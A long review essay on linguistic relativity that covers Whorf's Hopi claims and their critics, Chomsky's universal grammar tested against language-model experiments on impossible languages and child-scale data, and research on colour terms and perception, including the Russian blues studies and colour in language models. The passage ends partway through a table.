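Whorf's defenders, among them the anthropologist John Lucy, reply that he never said the Hopi had no concept of time. They point out that he denied only that Hopi has words for "what we call time", by which he meant a uniform flow that people can divide into units and measure. His essays offer good support for this. In 1940 he called Hopi a "timeless language" but immediately added that it "recognizes psychological time", the experience of things getting later. In 1941 he explained how Hopi speakers say that someone left after the tenth day. According to Casad, Malotki also accepted that the Hopi understanding of time differs from the European one.

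The defence works against the popular version of Whorf's claim, but his description of the grammar was still wrong. He said that Hopi had no plurals for periods of time and almost no spatial metaphors for time, but Hopi speakers use both.

Whorf may have been closer to the truth about verbs. *Momoyam piktota* can mean "the women are making piki" (a thin bread) or "the women were making piki". Adding *-ni* to the verb gives "the women will be making piki". Malotki analysed *-ni* as a future tense. But Hopi speakers also use it about the past, in sentences such as *nu' as saytini*, which can mean "I was going to smile". Some linguists therefore think that *-ni* marks an event as unrealised, whenever it was supposed to happen. This is similar to Whorf's idea of a verb form for expectation.

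Even if some difference remains, the language may not cause it. Gipper thought that the Hopi experience time mainly as a cycle of seasons and ceremonies. In one house he noticed a stopped alarm clock, which the family had used to get the children ready for the school bus and no longer needed. But he thought that all traditional farming peoples experience time this way, including those in Europe, who speak the languages that Whorf held responsible for the opposite view. If Gipper is right, the way of life explains the difference better than the grammar does.

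### The demand for independent evidence

Malotki's book corrected Whorf's account of the language, but Whorf's argument would have been circular even if that account had been right. Eric Lenneberg, then working at Harvard and MIT, made this criticism in 1953. Whorf observed that Hopi speakers don't talk about days as if they were objects. He inferred that they don't think of days as objects either, and concluded that their language had shaped their thinking. But his main evidence about their thinking was the way they talked, the same circularity that made Humboldt's theory untestable.

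An example from Gipper shows how easily such an inference can go wrong. Germans say *fünf Pfund*, literally "five pound", and English speakers say that something is "five foot" long, both with a singular noun. These speakers plainly have no trouble thinking of pounds and feet as separate, countable units, though Whorf's reasoning implies that they should.

Whorf wrote about Hopi behaviour as well as Hopi grammar, so his argument was not completely circular. But he already knew the grammar when he chose which customs to discuss and decided what they meant. He might have connected a different grammar to the same customs just as convincingly. He also denied that anyone could predict a custom from a grammatical feature, so no custom could prove him wrong.

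Lenneberg wanted researchers to describe language and thinking separately before asking whether they were related. This required non-linguistic tests, such as memory tests. It also helped to choose a subject that researchers could describe without relying on any one language, so Lenneberg and the psychologist Roger Brown studied colour.

Relativity was now becoming a hypothesis for experimenters to test. *Popularizing linguistic relativity* (Moschonas 2020) places this in a second phase, after Whorf had spread the idea through his essays. Lenneberg attended a conference in Chicago in March 1953 at the invitation of the linguist Harry Hoijer, who had studied with Sapir. According to the linguist Colin Gorrie, Hoijer coined the term "Sapir–Whorf hypothesis" the following year, when Sapir and Whorf were both dead. Neither had stated a testable proposition, as McElvenny notes, so experimenters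 had to write their own. A failed experiment may therefore refute a claim that Sapir and Whorf never made.

Reference works nevertheless credited the hypothesis to both men. An entry in the *Columbia Encyclopedia* describes it as the theory that language limits what people can think, and gives as an example the "rich vocabulary" for snow in Eskimo, an older name for the languages of the Inuit and Yupik peoples. Boas had mentioned four Eskimo words for snow in 1911. In 1940 Whorf listed five kinds of snow and said that an Eskimo would use a different word for each, but gave none of the words. Later writers raised the number to fifty, a hundred or more. English also has several such words, including "slush", "sleet" and "blizzard", so the contrast between the languages was never as sharp as the story implies.

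In the mid-twentieth century, the American linguist Joseph Greenberg examined the larger claim that each language contains a worldview. Whorf had said that a worldview rests on "fashions of speaking" that run through a language's vocabulary and grammar together, rather than on any single feature such as tense. If he was right, the different parts of a language should express the same outlook. Greenberg reviewed several supposed links between language and culture from a wide range of languages and, as McElvenny recounts, reported that he could not find "any underlying semantic patterns" of the kind a worldview would require.

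This is evidence against Humboldt and Whorf's idea that a worldview runs through a whole language. It doesn't rule out smaller effects of particular words or grammatical rules. Greenberg later compared the grammars of the world's languages, as Gabelentz had proposed, but gave up trying to explain them by their speakers' mentality.

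## Chomsky's universal grammar and language models that learn without it

While Greenberg was comparing the world's grammars, the American linguist Noam Chomsky argued that their differences are superficial. Like Humboldt, Chomsky believed that the structure of language reveals the structure of the mind, but he meant the mind that all people share. As *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* recounts, he imagined a linguist from Mars who "might reasonably conclude that there is a single human language", with only minor variations.

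Chomsky used the term "universal grammar" for the faculty that lets children learn language. According to *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), he held that it is innate, unique to humans, and specific to language. It limits the grammars a child can consider, so a correct theory of it would allow every language that people can learn and exclude all others. Chomsky hoped the theory would explain both how children learn a language from limited evidence and why languages have so much in common.

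### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's main argument for universal grammar is that children know more about their language than they could have worked out from what they hear. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus argument, and their usual example is how English speakers form questions.

To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A child who hears many pairs like this could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "will", "can" or "is") or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work for short sentences, but they give different results when the subject contains its own clause, as in "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?"

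The wrong rule looks easier to learn because it depends only on word order. To use the right one, a child has to treat "the dog that can swim" as a single unit. Sentences that would show a child which rule is right are rare. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, and reports about 0.2% in its own collection of texts. Yet Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama reported in 1987 that children consistently use the right rule by about age four and a half.

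As Yang, Bisazza and colleagues present the argument, many possible rules fit what a child hears, and the input is too limited to rule out most of the wrong ones, but children reliably arrive at the right one. It isn't obvious how a general learning method could do this, so children must have an innate bias specific to language.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "it isn't obvious how children could learn this" to "they must be born with it". Children may also learn from sentences that aren't questions. Someone who says "The dog that can swim is hungry, so feed it" uses "it" to stand for "the dog that can swim", which is a clue that those words form a unit. It is hard to settle by argument whether such clues are enough. But for decades nobody could build a general learner that acquired much grammar from ordinary text, and this made Chomsky's conclusion look safer than it was.

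### Language models as a counterexample

Chomsky also argued that statistics could never reveal grammar. In 1957 he pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, though presumably nobody had ever said either. He thought any statistical model would therefore treat them as equally remote from English.

Modern language models don't have this limitation. Futrell and Mahowald describe tests of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, with phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". A model that used only the nearest noun would continue with "is". After plural subjects, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, and after singular subjects it did so in 79% of cases. People asked to produce the verb in such sentences get it right 85% of the time. In a stricter test, Ahuja and colleagues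 trained models on text in which every verb came right after its subject. The models still favoured the correct verb when other words came in between, although the training text fit a rule based on the nearest noun equally well.

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach because they learn a language without the innate grammatical knowledge that Chomsky had said was required. Futrell and Mahowald count him among those who also think that formal theories of grammar were useless, or worse, for building the only machines that can use language as people do. On this view, linguists should start again from neural networks.

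The success of language models seriously challenges the poverty of the stimulus argument. The fact that linguistics is useless to engineers is much weaker evidence against universal grammar, because a theory can describe something correctly without helping anyone build it.

The best-known reply came from Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, who wrote in a New York Times essay the same year that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". A child can learn any human language but supposedly cannot learn one that breaks the rules of universal grammar. If a model can learn both kinds of language equally well, its success with English doesn't explain why human languages are the way they are. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) quotes an email in which Chomsky compared such a model to a physical theory consisting of the words "Anything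 goes", which would be compatible with every law of nature but also with everything that never happens.

This would be a good objection if models learned impossible languages as easily as English. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) found that Chomsky and others who made the claim had cited only one experiment. In it, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, on unnatural text such as reversed sentences. The networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects.

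### Training models on impossible languages

Kallini and colleagues made their impossible languages by applying a rule to every sentence of an English corpus. The corpus, called BabyLM, contains about 100 million words and approximates what a child might hear and read. The researchers made three kinds of change:

- They shuffled the tokens, either at random or in a fixed way. In one language, for instance, all sentences of the same length had the same new order. In others, the shuffling stayed within small groups of three, five or ten neighbouring tokens.
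- They reversed the whole sentence, or the part after a randomly placed marker.
- They removed the ending from present-tense verbs and put a separate marker for singular or plural four words or four tokens later. "They clean his very messy bookshelf" became "They clean his very messy bookshelf P", where P stands for plural.

Each kind had a control language. For the verb markers, the control put P directly after "clean".

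The researchers then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, five for each language with different random starting points, and measured their perplexity on new sentences. Perplexity is $e^{E}$, where $E$ is the average prediction error per token, measured the same way as in training. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If a language is easier to learn, perplexity should fall faster and end up lower.

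Perplexity was lower for ordinary English than for any of the shuffled languages throughout training. It was highest for random shuffling, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then shuffles within small groups. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the verb-marker languages differed from theirs only slightly.

The researchers therefore looked at the markers separately. The models learned to put them four words or tokens later, but predicted them less well than the control models did. Kallini and colleagues also copied internal states from a sentence with a plural subject into a matching sentence with a singular one, to see which states changed the marker. All the models kept track of number in much the same way, first at the subject and later at the position just before the marker, though the control models learned to do so sooner.

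These results contradict the claim that models learn every language equally well. Kallini and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. GPT-2 predicts text from left to right, and people also process speech as it arrives, so languages with this property may be easier for both. The resulting bias towards human language would not be specific to grammar.

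But the experiment doesn't test the most important part of Chomsky's theory. In 2025 Tim Hunter objected that it doesn't compare impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrases. For example, a model can learn to put a marker directly after the verb without knowing what a phrase is. Putting the marker four places later is harder because the model has to count, whatever it knows about grammar.

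Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, similarly object that the impossible languages that gave models trouble were simply more complex or more random. This is convincing for shuffled languages where a model has to learn a separate order for every sentence length, but less so for shuffles of three tokens, which are easy to describe.

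### More languages and larger models

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues repeated the shuffling and reversal experiments in 12 languages, using translations of the same million or so sentences to keep the content equal. Every real language had a lower average perplexity than all its impossible versions, except that real Italian had a very slightly higher one than Italian with each pair of tokens swapped. For some languages, including French and Portuguese, some differences were no longer significant later in training.

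The results were less clear when the researchers compared all the languages with one another. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the models than English shuffled in groups of three. If lower perplexity meant that a language was more likely to be possible, this shuffled English would rank above Arabic.

The same study tested word orders that are merely absent from known languages, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". Perplexity didn't separate these from orders that do occur. But in a second test, models trained on the absent orders generalised less well than models trained on the natural languages.

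*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* tested nine languages with six kinds of change and reached the opposite conclusion from Kallini and colleagues. The real language was easier to learn than the altered version in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The results varied widely by type of change. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but reversing whole sentences left seven no harder, as did swapping the first and third tokens.

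This pattern is roughly what information locality predicts, because reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together and a swap near the beginning disturbs very little. But results for reversal have been inconsistent. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that reversed English was clearly harder than English for a small GPT-2 to learn. The nine-language study used different texts, a simpler way of dividing them into tokens and different training settings. Its researchers accept that such choices could have changed their results, but argue that a measure of what humans can learn shouldn't be so fragile, which is a fair criticism of both sides.

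*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each altered version of English than for its control.

| Change to English | GPT-2 (117 million weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
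| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

For most changes, the difference was far smaller in the large models. The exception was random shuffling, whose disadvantage grew from 33.6% in the smallest of the five Qwen models to 39.3% in the largest, probably because random order contains no rule to learn. Jia and colleagues consider these results closer to Chomsky's position than the earlier ones with small models.

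However, the large models had already learned from trillions of words of ordinary text before the researchers trained them on the impossible languages. An adult who knows English can learn to read it backwards, but this doesn't show that a baby could learn backwards English as a first language. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether a large model would learn the languages equally easily without that earlier training.

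### Can people learn impossible languages?

Chomsky's argument also needs evidence that people can't learn these languages, and there is little. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that an often-cited study by Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli focused on one person. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught volunteers real Italian rules and invented ones that depended on counting words. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that the volunteers learned the invented rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones.

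Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) write in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that the brain's language networks become progressively less active when people process impossible structures. The people studied may have been solving a puzzle instead of learning a language. If so, an "impossible" language is one whose rules people can't learn in the usual way, and a test that measures only how well a model learns those rules can't detect this. They add that linguists still have no solid theory of which grammars are impossible.

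Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, propose using the experiments to identify the biases that make a language easier or harder to learn. Researchers would then change the models to better separate possible from impossible languages, and ask whether people have similar biases. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one attempt, which gives a model a starting state intended to favour human-like structure. Looking for these biases is more useful than deciding whether models pass or fail, but it still depends on knowing what people can learn.

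### How much language a child hears

A more direct objection to Piantadosi is that models read far more than any child hears. By age five, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words, and most estimates fall between 10 and 50 million. The poverty of the stimulus argument is about what people can learn from that amount. A model that has read trillions of words may have seen thousands of the rare sentences that children are supposed to learn grammar without hearing.

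Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained models on collections of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller collections was transcribed speech. In one version, the researchers removed every sentence that directly demonstrated the rules they were testing. They then measured how often the models assigned lower perplexity to the grammatical sentence in each pair, with 50% expected from guessing.

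Small GPT-2 models trained on only 10 million words, with no direct examples of the grammar being tested, scored above chance on all four kinds of grammar in the test. They reached 68% on islands, which are places in a sentence that a question word cannot come from. English speakers say "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Nobody teaches children this rule, so the result is good evidence that ordinary text contains more clues than the argument assumes.

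The models did much worse on questions like the one about the swimming dog. They scored 56% after training on 10 million words and did no better with more, scoring 52% with 100 million. Even the 56% may mean little, because a much cruder model that looked only at runs of up to five words, and cannot represent clauses, scored 61% on the same pairs. A GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text scored 79%, and GPT-5.4, a far larger recent model, scored over 90% on every part of the test. Text therefore contains enough information to learn the rule, but no one has yet shown that the amount a child encounters is enough.

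Children's other experiences may account for some of the difference, since they see what people are talking about and can take part in conversations. But sight can't be essential, because blind children learn language too. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues tried to help the models with structure by training them on nested brackets, guiding them with the grammatical structure of each sentence, and making them temporarily favor recent words, to imitate a young child's limited memory. These changes improved the models' general command of grammar but didn't consistently help with the difficult cases.

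The amount of text also seems to affect how well models handle different languages. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave the Wug test to six models and 160 native speakers, using 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. Jean Berko devised the test in the 1950s to find out whether children know grammatical rules or only memorise words. A child sees one "wug", then two, and has to supply the plural of the invented word, "wugs".

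Five of the models did about as well as people overall, and four of them got every Spanish plural right. The sixth, an older model called BERT, failed almost completely. So most of the models could apply a rule to new words. Their accuracy was highest in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. The number of people who speak a language predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did.

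| Language | Speakers | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|
| English | about 1.5 billion | 0.29 |
| Spanish | about 488 million | 0.41 |
| Greek | about 12 million | 0.49 |
| Catalan | about 8 million | 0.42 |

The clearest evidence comes from Spanish and Catalan, which are almost equally complex. The models did much worse in Catalan, while the native speakers of the two languages didn't differ significantly. A child learning Catalan hears plenty of it no matter how few people speak it, but a model depends on how much Catalan text people have put online.

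Still, this is a small study. The two explanations predict the same order except for Greek and Catalan, and the models' scores in those two languages didn't differ significantly. The researchers also didn't know how much training text each language had, so they assumed that languages with more speakers had more.

### What a successful machine shows about people

Futrell and Mahowald take a position between Piantadosi and Chomsky. They agree with Chomsky that no one can learn from data alone. For example, a straight line and a wavy one can fit the same few points on a graph equally well. A learner who chooses the straight line does so because of an inductive bias, a preference the learner brings to the data. Language models also have inductive biases, which come from their design and training, so they are not blank slates.

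In Chomsky's theory, the learner's bias is a strict limit on which grammars a child can consider. Machine learning researchers used to think that any good learner needed such limits, because a learner that could represent almost anything would memorise its examples. But very large neural networks, which have enough capacity to memorise their training data, still generalise well, often better than more restricted ones. They can represent complicated patterns but tend to settle on simple ones. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that people might still have strict limits, but that successful learning is no longer a reason to assume them.

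They don't think language models make linguistics obsolete. A neuroscientist who could predict every signal in a brain would still find it useful to say that a person wants coffee. Similarly, even if nothing inside a model corresponds neatly to "the subject of the sentence", linguists need the concept to explain why the model writes "the keys are". They also expect models and people to share some methods, because a hard problem may have few good solutions. For example, artificial networks trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in animal brains.

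The linguist Philip Resnik doubts that this applies to language. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, so similar abilities can depend on very different mechanisms. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark they could examine. That is a good reason to study language models, but it leaves open the possibility that a model's method differs from the human one.

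The largest models learn the grammar of questions from text without innate rules of grammar. This refutes the claim that nothing could do so, but children may still have such rules. Children also learn questions with embedded clauses far more efficiently than the models do, so they must have some advantage. It could be universal grammar, a better general method of learning, or something in how they use language with other people. Futrell and Mahowald accept that children's learning bias may be innate and even specific to language, but they reject the assumption that it has to be.

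Whether universal grammar exists doesn't settle the question of linguistic relativity. If it exists, all children combine words into phrases under the same limits, but Russian still requires a choice between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue), and English doesn't. If it doesn't exist, languages may resemble one another because people everywhere have similar memory capacities and similar things to say. Neither result would establish whether the two Russian words make it easier to see the difference between two blues.

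## Colour words and colour perception

People can tell nearly two million colours apart but usually recall only about 30 colour categories, according to *NICE*, a paper on computer models of colour naming. Every language therefore groups a huge number of colours under a few words, and the boundaries between these groups differ across languages. To describe colours without words, researchers use colour spaces such as CIELAB, in which each colour has three coordinates and the distance between two colours approximates how different they look.

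With such a measure, researchers can test for categorical perception, in which people tell two things apart more easily when they belong to different categories than when they are equally different but belong to the same one. For example, an English speaker might distinguish a green from a blue faster than two greens that are just as far apart. If people show the effect only at their own language's category boundaries, the language is probably responsible.

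### Colour names, memory and similarity

Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg used only English in their 1954 experiment. They measured how easily people could name each of 24 colours by recording how quickly people answered, how short the names were and how much people agreed on them. Other participants saw some of the colours briefly and then looked for them on a chart of 120. These participants recognised the easily named colours better, especially when they had to remember several at once or wait longer.

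The memory task provided the separate evidence about thinking that Whorf had lacked, but it didn't show that the names changed how the colours looked. Steven Pinker argued, in reply to experiments of this kind, that people remember both an image and a word, and that two unreliable memories are better than one. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) quote his reply in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*.

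In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued for universalism. They asked native speakers of 20 languages which of 330 colour chips each basic colour term covered, and which chip was its best example. A basic term is a common word that isn't limited to one kind of object and doesn't name a shade of another colour, so "red" counts but "blond" and "crimson" don't. The best examples were much the same across languages. Berlin and Kay concluded that languages have between two and eleven basic terms and acquire them in a partly fixed order. A language with only two has one for dark colours and one for light colours, and the third term to be added is usually red. They allowed that Russian, which has two words for blue, might have twelve.

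Berlin and Kay recorded how people name colours. *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* treats their findings as proof that basic colour perception is universal, whatever names a language uses. That goes too far, because similarities in vocabulary are no better evidence about perception than differences are.

Kay himself later found an effect of language. In 1984 he and Willett Kempton compared English speakers with speakers of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico that has one word for green and blue. Participants saw three chips and chose the one most different from the others. English speakers exaggerated differences across the boundary between green and blue, but Tarahumara speakers did not. Kay and Kempton then let English speakers see only two of the three chips at a time, so the middle chip was the greener of one pair and the bluer of the other. Calling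 it "green" or "blue" no longer helped, and the exaggeration disappeared.

The second experiment is good evidence that the names caused the exaggeration. But the question had no correct answer, so participants may have used the names to guess, as Pinker objected.

### The Russian blues

Winawer and colleagues designed a task with a correct answer and almost nothing to remember. They made 20 shades of blue, from light to dark. On each trial, participants saw one square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares was identical to the upper one. All three squares stayed on the screen until the participant answered. The wrong square was either two steps from the correct one in the series, which made the choice hard, or four steps away, which made it easy.

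The analysis included 21 native speakers of Russian and 21 of English. At the end, each Russian speaker sorted the shades into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and each English speaker sorted them into "light blue" and "dark blue". Both groups put the boundary in almost the same place, so the English speakers could also make the distinction. The researchers used each person's boundary to decide which pairs of shades crossed it.

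Everyone did the task in three conditions. In one, they only matched colours. In the verbal condition, they saw an eight-digit number, rehearsed it silently through eight colour trials, and then had to distinguish it from a number that differed by one digit. In the spatial condition, they remembered which four squares of a grid were black. A pretest had shown that the two memory tasks were equally difficult.

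The table shows average response times for the hard pairs, in milliseconds. The category advantage is how much faster people were when the two shades lay on different sides of the boundary. Because of rounding, it can differ by one millisecond from the difference between the times shown.

| Speakers and second task | Across the boundary | Within a category | Category advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
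| Russian, none | 1,164 | 1,288 | 124 |
| Russian, spatial | 1,162 | 1,270 | 109 |
| Russian, verbal | 1,325 | 1,260 | −64 |
| English, none | 900 | 914 | 14 |
| English, spatial | 911 | 922 | 11 |
| English, verbal | 952 | 955 | 3 |

Russian speakers had a clear advantage at the boundary. Remembering the grid barely changed it, but rehearsing digits removed it. While rehearsing digits, Russian speakers were slower across the boundary than within a category, though that reversal could be due to chance. English speakers had no significant advantage in any condition, and neither group had one for the easy pairs.

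Rehearsing digits removed the advantage, so it must have depended on using words at that moment, not on permanently sharper vision at this boundary. Winawer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the words affected visual processing itself or only a later decision.

With no second task, Russian speakers matched the hard pairs faster across the category boundary than within a category, but they were also less accurate (87% correct compared with 93%), as if they were hurrying. The researchers answer that accuracy barely differed between the spatial and verbal conditions, while the speed advantage changed completely. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the 109-millisecond advantage in the spatial condition more convincing than the 124-millisecond advantage with no second task.

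### Attempts to repeat the result

He, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Language and Color Perception*, found a similar effect in Mongolian, which also has separate words for light blue (*qinker*) and dark blue (*huhe*), while Chinese has one word for both. Participants saw a ring of 12 squares and said whether the odd one out was on the left or right. The 32 Mongolian speakers took 849 milliseconds to answer when the odd blue had a different name from the rest and 913 when it had the same name. They showed no such difference for greens, which have a single name in Mongolian. The 32 Chinese speakers showed no such difference for either colour. In another experiment, with 40 Mongolian speakers, a verbal task disrupted the effect but a spatial task did not.

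Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the original task and did not find the advantage. In Aberdeen, 17 Russian speakers and 18 English-speaking controls matched 15 of the 20 original blues. Each pair of shades appeared 40 times, compared with 4 times in the 2007 study. Neither group was significantly faster at the boundary. The researchers then preregistered a test of 20 people in Moscow who had grown up speaking only Russian, and again found no advantage.

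The two Russian words did affect naming. In Aberdeen, Russian speakers switched from *siniy* to *goluboy* more abruptly than the controls switched from "dark blue" to "light blue". But in Moscow the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy* moved when the researchers showed darker or lighter shades more often, whereas the boundary between light blue and green did not.

Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the 2007 advantage came from the shades themselves. Equal steps in a colour space don't guarantee equal response times, and people in Aberdeen took longer over dark pairs. The original analysis compared boundary pairs with an average of lighter and darker pairs. If a group takes 1,000 milliseconds over light pairs and boundary pairs but 1,200 over dark ones, its average within a category is 1,100, which looks like a category advantage of 100 milliseconds even if words played no part. Such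 differences tend to be larger in slower people, and the Russian speakers in 2007 were 147 milliseconds slower overall than the English speakers.

Darkness could well account for some of the advantage, but it doesn't explain the effect of rehearsing digits. The dark pairs were the same in that condition, so an advantage due to darkness should have remained, as it did in the spatial condition. Martinovic and colleagues repeated only the condition without a second task. However, each person in the 2007 study completed only about 12 hard trials across the boundary in each condition, so the contrast between digits and grids depends on few responses. Darkness also explains the Mongolian result less well. The Chinese speakers saw the same blues and were only slightly faster overall, yet they had no advantage across the boundary.

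Other experiments measured the smallest colour difference people can see. Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner found that this threshold was no lower at category boundaries, although people often responded faster there when the difference was clearly visible. Debi Roberson and colleagues tested a boundary that exists in Korean but not in English. Korean speakers responded faster to colour differences across it, but their thresholds were the same as English speakers'. So if colour words help, they seem to help people respond to differences they can already see.

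Other evidence came from comparing the two halves of the brain. The left half usually handles language and also first processes what appears on a person's right. In 2006 Aubrey Gilbert and colleagues reported that people found a green among blues, or a blue among greens, faster than a different shade of the same colour, but only when it appeared on the right. Gilda Drivonikou and colleagues soon found this category effect on both sides, though it was stronger on the right. According to *Chromatic Perceptual Learning but No Category Effects without Linguistic Input*, category effects in infants are stronger in the right half of the brain, and effects in the left half appear at around the age when children learn colour words.

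Martinovic and colleagues list four later studies that failed to reproduce the difference between left and right, which had been a neat case for the influence of language. The effects in infants also show that some colour categories don't come from words, because infants don't have words yet. These early categories can't explain the Mongolian result, though, since Mongolian and Chinese speakers presumably start life with the same ones.

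### When people rely on the category

*The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* (Cibelli, Xu and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation for the mixed record. It proposes that people recall a colour by combining a memory of the particular shade, which is accurate on average but imprecise, with the colour's category, which indicates roughly where the shade was in the colour space. The less certain the memory, the more they rely on the category.

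In its simplest form, the model gives the remembered colour as

$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_m^2}\,s + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_m^2}\,\mu_c .$$

Here $s$ is the shade the person saw and $\mu_c$ is the best example of its category. The uncertainty of the memory is $\sigma_m^2$, and $\sigma_c^2$ measures how widely the category spreads. If the memory is exact, $\sigma_m^2$ is zero and the category has no effect.

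As an example, a scale runs from 0 to 100, with the best green at 20, the best blue at 80 and the boundary at 50. If $\sigma_c^2$ is 100 and $\sigma_m^2$ is 25, each remembered colour moves a fifth of the way towards the best example of its category. A green at 48 becomes 42.4 and a blue at 52 becomes 57.6, so a gap of 4 grows to 15.2. Two blues at 52 and 56 become 57.6 and 60.8, so their gap shrinks from 4 to 3.2. This is the equivalent in memory of categorical perception. If the memory is much sharper, with $\sigma_m^2$ at 1, the gap across the boundary grows only from 4 to about 4.6, an increase that an experiment could easily miss.

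Cibelli and colleagues tested this by asking English speakers to recreate colours on a colour wheel, with the original in view or after a short delay. Their errors were larger after the delay. A version of the model with both "green" and "blue" predicted the errors better than versions with one category or none.

Cibelli and colleagues then applied the model to Roberson's earlier data from speakers of English, Berinmo (a language of Papua New Guinea) and Himba (spoken in Namibia). Berinmo and Himba each have five basic colour terms. The participants had seen a colour and then picked it out from a pair. Cibelli and colleagues made a version of the model for each language, based on how its speakers name colours. The Berinmo model predicted Berinmo speakers' memory with an average squared error of 0.0017, compared with 0.0080 for the English model. In all the comparisons, the model for the speakers'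 own language did better.

The model also explains why, when two colours belong to the same category, people choose correctly more often if the colour they saw is the better example. Memory shifts that colour towards the category's best example, and so away from the alternative. The worse example shifts towards the alternative, so people are more likely to confuse the two.

Much of the evidence on colour fits this account. In Brown and Lenneberg's experiment, names helped more when people had more colours to remember or had to wait longer. Russian speakers had an advantage with similar blues but not with clearly different ones. If people use the category by silently naming the colour, rehearsing digits would prevent them from doing so. The account also combines universalism with relativity, because everyone has the same colour space but languages divide it into different categories.

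Failed replications are harder to judge. Cibelli and colleagues suggest that people in those experiments may have been too certain of what they saw to need the category. But Martinovic and colleagues used colour pairs as similar as the hard pairs in the 2007 study, so it isn't obvious that their participants were more certain. Unless researchers measure or vary uncertainty separately, they can explain away any missing effect this way. The delay experiment shows how to vary uncertainty, but nobody seems to have done this with the Russian blues.

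### What models learn about colour from text

Researchers can use language models to study how much of the structure of colour is present in what people write. There is some reason to expect little. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that people born blind learn from language much of what sighted people know about how animals look, but learn colour least well.

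Early results with models were nevertheless encouraging. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how several text-trained models arrange colour words with how CIELAB arranges the colours. The two arrangements matched to a significant degree, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Writers evidently use "red" and "orange" in ways that reflect how similar the colours look, so a model can learn some of that similarity from text alone.

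In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colours are. The ratings correlated with people's and reproduced the colour wheel, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to purple and back to red. In a naming test, GPT-4's answers in English and Russian differed in much the same way as those of English and Russian speakers. For example, it used separate words for light and dark blue in Russian.

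The naming test is good evidence that the model had learned how Russians talk about blue, but not that working in Russian changed how well it could tell blues apart. Marjieh and colleagues also presented each colour as a hex code, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue to mix (#0000FF is pure blue), so a model can get some of the similarities from the numbers alone. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, although this didn't clearly improve its judgements of colour in particular.

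Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined the internal states of six models, rather than their answers. One of the models had also learned from images. The material included 8,521 plain descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages and 21,364 more imaginative ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six. At every layer, the researchers measured how well the similarities between descriptions matched the distances between the colours in CIELAB, and how well the similarities in one language matched those in another for the same colours. Both measures run from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

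The match with CIELAB was only about 0 to 0.2. On the colour descriptions, it peaked within the first few layers and had fallen by about 80% at the last layer. The match between languages was much higher, at about 0.15 to 0.7, but it also tended to fall across the layers, as the table shows.

| Model | Embeddings | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
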